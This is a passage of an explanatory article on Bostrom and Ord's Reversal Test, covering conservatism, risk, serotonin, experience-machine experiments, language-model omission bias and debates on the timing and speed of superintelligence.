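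If Cohen is right, we have a reason to preserve existing things that are valuable. Nebel suggests that changing human intelligence in either direction could damage such things, for example our ways of life or our culture's picture of itself. He does not think that being the status quo is in itself a reason to preserve something. In his example, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, changing every sign and adjusting every driver's memory. Parliament would have no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now.

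A conservative's reason to preserve existing value passes the Reversal Test, though it can be outweighed. Suppose a conservative counts existing value at one and a half times its amount, so that ways of life worth 10 count as 15. If higher intelligence would replace them with new ones worth 12, and lower intelligence with new ones worth 8, the conservative rejects both changes, although the first would increase total value. If higher intelligence would instead bring ways of life worth 20, the conservative would accept the change and regret what it destroyed.

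Conservatism of this kind undermines the simple test's reasoning that a parameter's present value is unlikely to be a local optimum. If existing things have extra weight, small changes in either direction that destroy them will tend to look worse, wherever the parameter is. Because the extra weight moves with the status quo, it would not be a coincidence if the present value were a local optimum.

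Cohen thought the test did not apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord had limited their question to consequences and he was not claiming that preservation has the best consequences. Nebel replies that acting rightly can itself make an outcome better. He imagines that he could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. More people die if he leaves her the lifebuoy, but that may still be the better outcome, because in the other he has killed his mother. Similarly, a world in which people rightly preserve valuable things may be better for that reason. A consequentialist will not accept this, because it makes the goodness of an outcome depend on the rightness of the act.

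It is less clear what a rise in average intelligence would destroy. People do not cherish an average, and most friendships, novels and colleges would probably survive if everybody became slightly cleverer. The objection is stronger against changes large enough to make people lose interest in what they now love. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* develops this idea from the work of the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who is less concerned with whether an enhanced person would be the same person than with what makes continuing to live valuable to them. On this view, a drug that slowed ageing would be easier to accept than a large increase in intelligence, because it would be less likely to change what people care about most.

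The poisoned-water story is also awkward for conservatives. When the poison fades and intelligence rises, existing ways of life change as much as they would after an ordinary enhancement. If people felt little regret about the rise, their reason to preserve the old level was probably weak.

### Risk and the Australopithecus story

Conservatives of Cohen's kind can oppose enhancement even if they expect it to succeed. Many other opponents fear that it will go wrong. Bostrom and Ord discuss this fear as the argument from risk. On this argument, even if the present level of intelligence is probably not the best, it may be prudent to leave it alone if the possible losses from changing it are much larger than the possible gains.

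Bostrom and Ord reply that the benefits are uncertain too. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen modern technology, let alone music, poetry and humour. Bostrom and Ord suggest that we are in the same position, and that greater intelligence might bring goods we can't yet imagine. If so, we have no reason to assume that the possible losses are larger than the possible gains.

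Clarke is less impressed by the tribe's potential gains. He agrees that cleverer *Australopithecus* would probably have worked out how to live longer, which counts in favour of the change. But he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, because people who lead uncomplicated lives in pre-industrial groups seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial societies. Bostrom and Ord might answer that the tribe's own biases would stop it from weighing the benefits fairly. Clarke thinks this would be speculation, because many biases distort human thinking in different directions and combine in unexpected ways.

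His evidence about happiness doesn't quite fit the case. People in pre-industrial societies are as intelligent as everyone else, so the comparison suggests that industry has not made people happier, but it is little evidence about the effects of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord also think that poetry and music are worth having for more than the happiness they bring. But the story does have a weakness, because it leaves out the possibility that enhancement goes wrong. Human intelligence rose over millions of years, and natural selection removed many of the failures. A tribe that tried to make the same change all at once, with a technology it barely understood, might not have survived.

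### Attempts that backfire

Clarke's own objection centers on the possibility of such a failure. He separates two kinds of harm that opponents of enhancement tend to conflate. A successful enhancement might have bad side effects, as when cleverer people invent more destructive weapons. An attempt at enhancement might also backfire, failing and leaving things worse than before. Conservatives have long made a similar argument about revolutions, which can destroy working institutions without producing the better society the revolutionaries wanted.

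An invented example shows why backfiring matters to the test. Suppose an attempt to raise a trait has a 90% chance of success, worth 10, and a 10% chance of disaster, worth −150. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6. Suppose also that lowering the trait would be worth −10. A sensible person would reject both attempts. But the present level is not a local optimum, because a slightly higher level would be better if we could reach it safely.

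Bostrom and Ord ask why our position "cannot be improved". This wording doesn't fit well for someone who thinks it can be improved but rejects the attempt as too dangerous. Clarke argues that the test needs different wording and that the burden of proof is lighter than it seems. A version that allows for backfiring would go roughly as follows. If an attempt to change a parameter in one direction seems bad, consider an attempt to change it in the other. Someone who thinks both would be bad should give a reason that doesn't depend on attachment to the status quo, but they don't have to show that the present level is the best one.

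Accepting the risk that a change might backfire as a reason to oppose it improves the test, but could make it too easy to pass, because almost any change might backfire. Someone who opposes gene therapy for this reason should be able to say how it might go wrong and why the damage would be hard to repair. They should also worry about other changes that are equally uncertain. A person who cites unknown dangers against a memory drug but accepts giving every child a smartphone may just be more comfortable with the technology they already have.

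Clarke also concludes that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, because it cannot settle disputes that depend on rival intuitions about risk. In the example, such a dispute can easily arise. If p is the probability of disaster, the attempt is worth 10(1 − p) − 150p, or 10 − 160p, which is positive only if p is below 6.25%. Somebody who estimates p at 5% expects a gain of 2, while an estimate of 10% gives an expected loss of 6. For a technology that nobody has tried, there may be no evidence for preferring one estimate to the other.

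People can also agree on the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. If a gamble has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 150, one person might accept it because its expected value is positive, while a more cautious person might refuse to risk the large loss. Clarke notes that many opponents of enhancement are cautious in a way that resembles the precautionary principle, the idea that we should avoid possible serious harm even when the evidence for it is incomplete. Such people would also object to lowering intelligence, so asking them about it doesn't reveal whether they are too cautious.

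Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is medically safe, which rules out brain damage but not the possibility that a more intelligent society would be unstable. A government could first test a real therapy in a small trial, which would limit the damage from a medical failure and help to show whether the risk was nearer 5% or 10%. A trial would be much less informative about the social risks, such as an arms race or a new ruling class, because these might appear only after millions of people had been enhanced.

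## Later uses in enhancement ethics, transhumanism and arguments about AI

Several philosophers who used the test worked at Oxford, where Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on future technologies and large-scale risks, from 2005 until it closed in 2024. They mostly used it to defend enhancement. Philosophers and psychologists also reversed the default in experiments, and the dispute about who bears the burden of proof has come up again in arguments about artificial intelligence.

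### Serotonin and moral judgement

Bostrom and Ord imagined a hypothetical therapy, but Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, applied the test to citalopram, an antidepressant that doctors already prescribe. It raises the level of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. In an experiment by Crockett and colleagues, people who took citalopram became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, for example by pushing a man in front of a runaway train to save five others.

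The philosopher John Harris usually defends enhancement, but he and Sarah Chan thought this result counted against using drugs to improve moral behaviour. They called serotonin a "moral de-enhancer", arguing that it made people less utilitarian, gave emotion too much influence, and might stop people from using force when they should. Their example of justified force was Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253 while other passengers stayed in their seats.

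Kahane and Savulescu reply that if more serotonin makes moral judgement worse, less might make it better. Researchers already know how to lower serotonin. If Schuringa acted because he had less of it than the other passengers, that is a reason to lower it in some other people too. Kahane and Savulescu doubt that serotonin explains what he did, since the experiment was about harming innocent people and the drug affected only participants with high empathic concern. But anyone who opposes both raising and lowering serotonin has to argue that the present level is best, and they see no reason why evolution would have produced the level that makes people morally best.

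Kahane and Savulescu also extend the test from populations to individuals. Even if the average level of a trait were best, most people would not have it. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so only about 5% of people score within one point of 100. If 100 were the best score for everyone, nearly everyone would benefit from a change, about half of them from a lower score. This argument is weaker if different people do best at different levels, or if a group benefits from variety. They accept that some variety in people's aversion to harm may be good. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if each person already had the level that was best for them or for the group.

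The reply to Harris and Chan works better against objections to the drug's effects than against objections to the method. Harris and Chan prefer education, good examples and moral reasoning. Someone who thinks people should change their moral views only in response to reasons can reject drugs that raise or lower serotonin, whatever the best level is. Serotonin also affects mood and much else, so a level that is too high for good judgement about runaway trains might be right for other purposes. An objector who could show this would pass the Reversal Test.

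Kahane and Savulescu suggest that a general reply to critics of enhancement is to ask why we shouldn't enhance whatever the critic is afraid of losing. If Sandel worries that parents will become less open to the unbidden, for example, he should explain what would be wrong with a drug that made them more open to it. Sandel could answer that taking a drug to acquire the right attitude is itself an attempt at control. But then he would be objecting to the means, which would need a separate argument.

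### Biases against enhancement

In *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014) list seven biases that may affect people's views on cognitive enhancement. Most of them, such as status quo bias, loss aversion and a preference for natural things, would make people too hostile to it. Optimism about risks would make people too favourable, and people who already take cognitive-enhancing drugs may play down bad news about them. Caviola and colleagues conclude that attitudes are probably too negative overall. The number of biases on each side doesn't establish this, because one strong bias can outweigh several weak ones. Some of the biases also overlap, since loss aversion and risk aversion may cause status quo bias.

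One bias on the list is scope insensitivity, the tendency to give too little weight to how many people a decision affects. Caviola and colleagues mention Bostrom's 2008 estimate that raising every scientist's mental performance by 1% would produce a gain equal to 100,000 times the average scientist's contribution. The estimate assumes that there are about ten million scientists and that thinking 1% better produces 1% more science. If he is right, a change too small to notice in any one person could be very valuable in total. The Reversal Test is strongest here because the change is tiny and hardly anyone would want to make every scientist think 1% worse.

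Caviola and colleagues accept that people who value the status quo for its own sake after thinking about it are not making a mistake, but they doubt that there are many such people.

Bostrom and Ord also propose an experiment in which researchers explain the Reversal Test to people and see whether their attitudes to enhancement change. They think a change would be reason to suspect that bias had played a part. But people might also change their minds to please the researcher, or because the exercise reminded them of a benefit they had overlooked. It would help to have a comparison group that read about the same benefits without taking the test.

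### The experience machine in reverse

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this as evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. But real life is the status quo for readers, so status quo bias might explain the refusal.

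De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, therefore reversed the story. He asked 72 American students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. He divided them equally among three versions of the story. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to leave when they were told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real.

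Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave 79 students in New Zealand a story close to Nozick's own, and 84% chose reality, compared with 54% for De Brigard's reversed story. Reversing the story therefore seems to reduce the preference for reality by about 30 percentage points. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because the two groups came from different countries and De Brigard's had only 24 students, so the true figure behind his 54% could easily be anywhere from 35% to 72%.

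The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out another explanation, that leaving the machine might mean losing everybody you know. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter. When he offered 140 Americans a place in a machine, 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already entered their own machines and would have no further contact with them, and 68% of that group thought they should accept. Much of what looks like attachment to the status quo may therefore be attachment to particular people, which Cohen would count as a good reason to keep things as they are.

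Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that De Brigard's story doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. If the bias favours reality in Nozick's story, it favours the machine in De Brigard's. If it moves answers by the same amount each way, then without it 69% would prefer reality, halfway between 84% and 54%. Reversing the default can therefore show that the default influences people without showing that their original judgement was wrong.

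Weijers tried to make neither option the status quo. In his story, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it, and must now choose one for good. About 55% of students thought he should choose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's story. But only 12 percentage points of the difference came from changing the status quo. The rest came from choosing for a stranger and from removing other distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work. An earlier run of the experiment also found a status quo effect of about 12 points.

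In that story, the machine was also much more enjoyable than reality. Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose the real one. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference. This is good evidence that people value reality for itself, although they may give it up for enough pleasure. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion help explain why people refuse the machine. They may contribute, but they don't seem to be the whole explanation.

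### Asking language models to reverse the default

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether imagining the opposite default makes judgements more consistent. They studied omission bias in AI language models, using 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In the first version of one dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you ask. In the second, the friend will do it unless you object. A model that answers "no" to both asking and objecting chooses inaction both times, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

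Eight models did this in 30% of the dilemmas on average. The researchers then told the models to give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, judge that version afresh, and finally answer the original question. The average rose to 57%, with an increase in all eight models. It fell to 21% when the models instead had to state a moral principle before answering, and to 14% when they had to think step by step. The drawback of these last two methods was that the models became more likely to choose action in both versions.

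Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that answers too early may use its later reasoning to justify inaction. The Reversal Test also starts with a judgement, so people who take it might do something similar. However, the prompt did not make the models explain why they rejected change in both directions, which is the test's main requirement. Most of the eight models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and people may respond differently. The result gives little reason to think the Reversal Test fails with people, but is a good reason to run the experiment that Caviola and colleagues proposed.

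### Nordmann on human-level AI

In his 2007 attack on speculative ethics, Nordmann accused Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof about AI as well as enhancement. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He thought people should therefore consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was giving human-level AI roughly even odds merely because nobody could rule it out.

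But Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on even odds. If there was a 10% chance of such a large change, it made sense for somebody to think about it. Nordmann was right that bare possibility isn't enough, since by the same reasoning we should prepare for anything that physics allows. He wanted evidence that the technology was on its way, and he distrusted forecasts that just extended a trend. One of his examples was a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words using brain signals. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and according to the workshop's draft minutes, it might match natural speech by 2020.

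Considering human-level AI before 2050 no longer looks like a distraction. People now use language models for advice on moral decisions, and philosophers argue about when to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. It is still very uncertain when human-level AI will arrive. Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world, and that the evidence doesn't justify being sure.

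### When to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how soon people should build superintelligence if only the interests of people who already exist count. He thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI often make. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing.

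His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and that, if all goes well, superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that building superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

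Nordmann's worry about speculation applies to the 1,400 years. In 2007 he criticised a similar argument that begins by supposing we could cure ageing and ends by treating doubts about the research as complicity in murder. Bostrom's calculation is openly conditional, but its result depends heavily on the assumption that a safe superintelligence would bring such a cure. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that it would, and that otherwise people would still have 40 years left. Life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 25%.

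People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if research lowers the risk very quickly, and waiting achieves little if research is very slow. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

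On his assumptions, waiting can lower life expectancy even if it makes launching safer. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, so that about 88% of them would survive a five-year wait. If launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, waiting five years raises life expectancy only if it cuts that risk to below about 10%.

Person-affecting ethics, a possible defence for opponents of enhancement in 2006, here favours speed, because the people whom superintelligence might save are already alive. But if future generations also count, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everybody now living, so even cutting the risk from 20% to 19% might justify waiting five years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,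 he says that the paper leaves out other important factors, which people would have to consider before deciding which timeline is best overall.

### Faster or slower AI

Bostrom's calculation compares the results of different launch dates and doesn't depend on accusing anyone of status quo bias. But one can also apply the Reversal Test to the speed of AI progress. Someone who thinks faster progress would be bad should consider whether slower progress would be good.

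People who want to slow AI down pass the test because they favor a change from the present speed, as Sandel may on parental control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everybody, want a global ban on advanced AI with no fixed end date. They may be wrong about the danger, but they are not defending the present speed. People who want AI to go faster also pass. The test challenges people who oppose both a slowdown and an acceleration. An official might think, for example, that a slowdown would give the lead to less careful developers and an acceleration would leave too little time for safety research. Both worries may be reasonable, but nobody chose the present speed because it was best for humanity, so the official should explain why the two dangers happen to balance at that speed.

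AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes the objection that fast progress is safer than slow progress. One version is that researchers do their best safety work just before they build a dangerous system, so they should get close to that point quickly. Someone who believes this should consider whether progress even faster than today's would be safer still. If they think it wouldn't be, they need to explain why today's speed is fast enough.

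Some opponents of a pause in AI development say that its supporters bear the burden of proof, because governments do not pause most new technologies. As in the poisoned-water story, "status quo" can mean either the present state of the world or what happens if nobody intervenes. The two differ here because, without intervention, AI keeps improving and the world changes. A supporter of a pause might be too attached to the present world, while an opponent might be too attached to letting things take their course. The Reversal Test gives no reason to suspect one of them of bias more than the other.

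The test is also harder to apply when a change is irreversible. Launching superintelligence a year earlier or later is a small change of date, but a launch may be impossible to undo, while people who wait can still launch it next year. If they would learn something useful in the meantime, they have a reason to delay that has nothing to do with the status quo. Opponents of a pause ask whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution for the same reason. Supporters can reply that the industrial revolution's good results don't show that caution would have been unreasonable beforehand. The value of waiting depends on what people would learn and how many would die in the meantime, which the test doesn't measure.

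The test is weaker still as an argument for building superintelligence at all. Bostrom and Ord reason about raising or lowering a trait that people already have. A superintelligent machine would be a new agent, possibly with goals that conflict with ours. Someone can consistently think that humanity would be better off if people were cleverer and that building machines cleverer than people would be a disaster.
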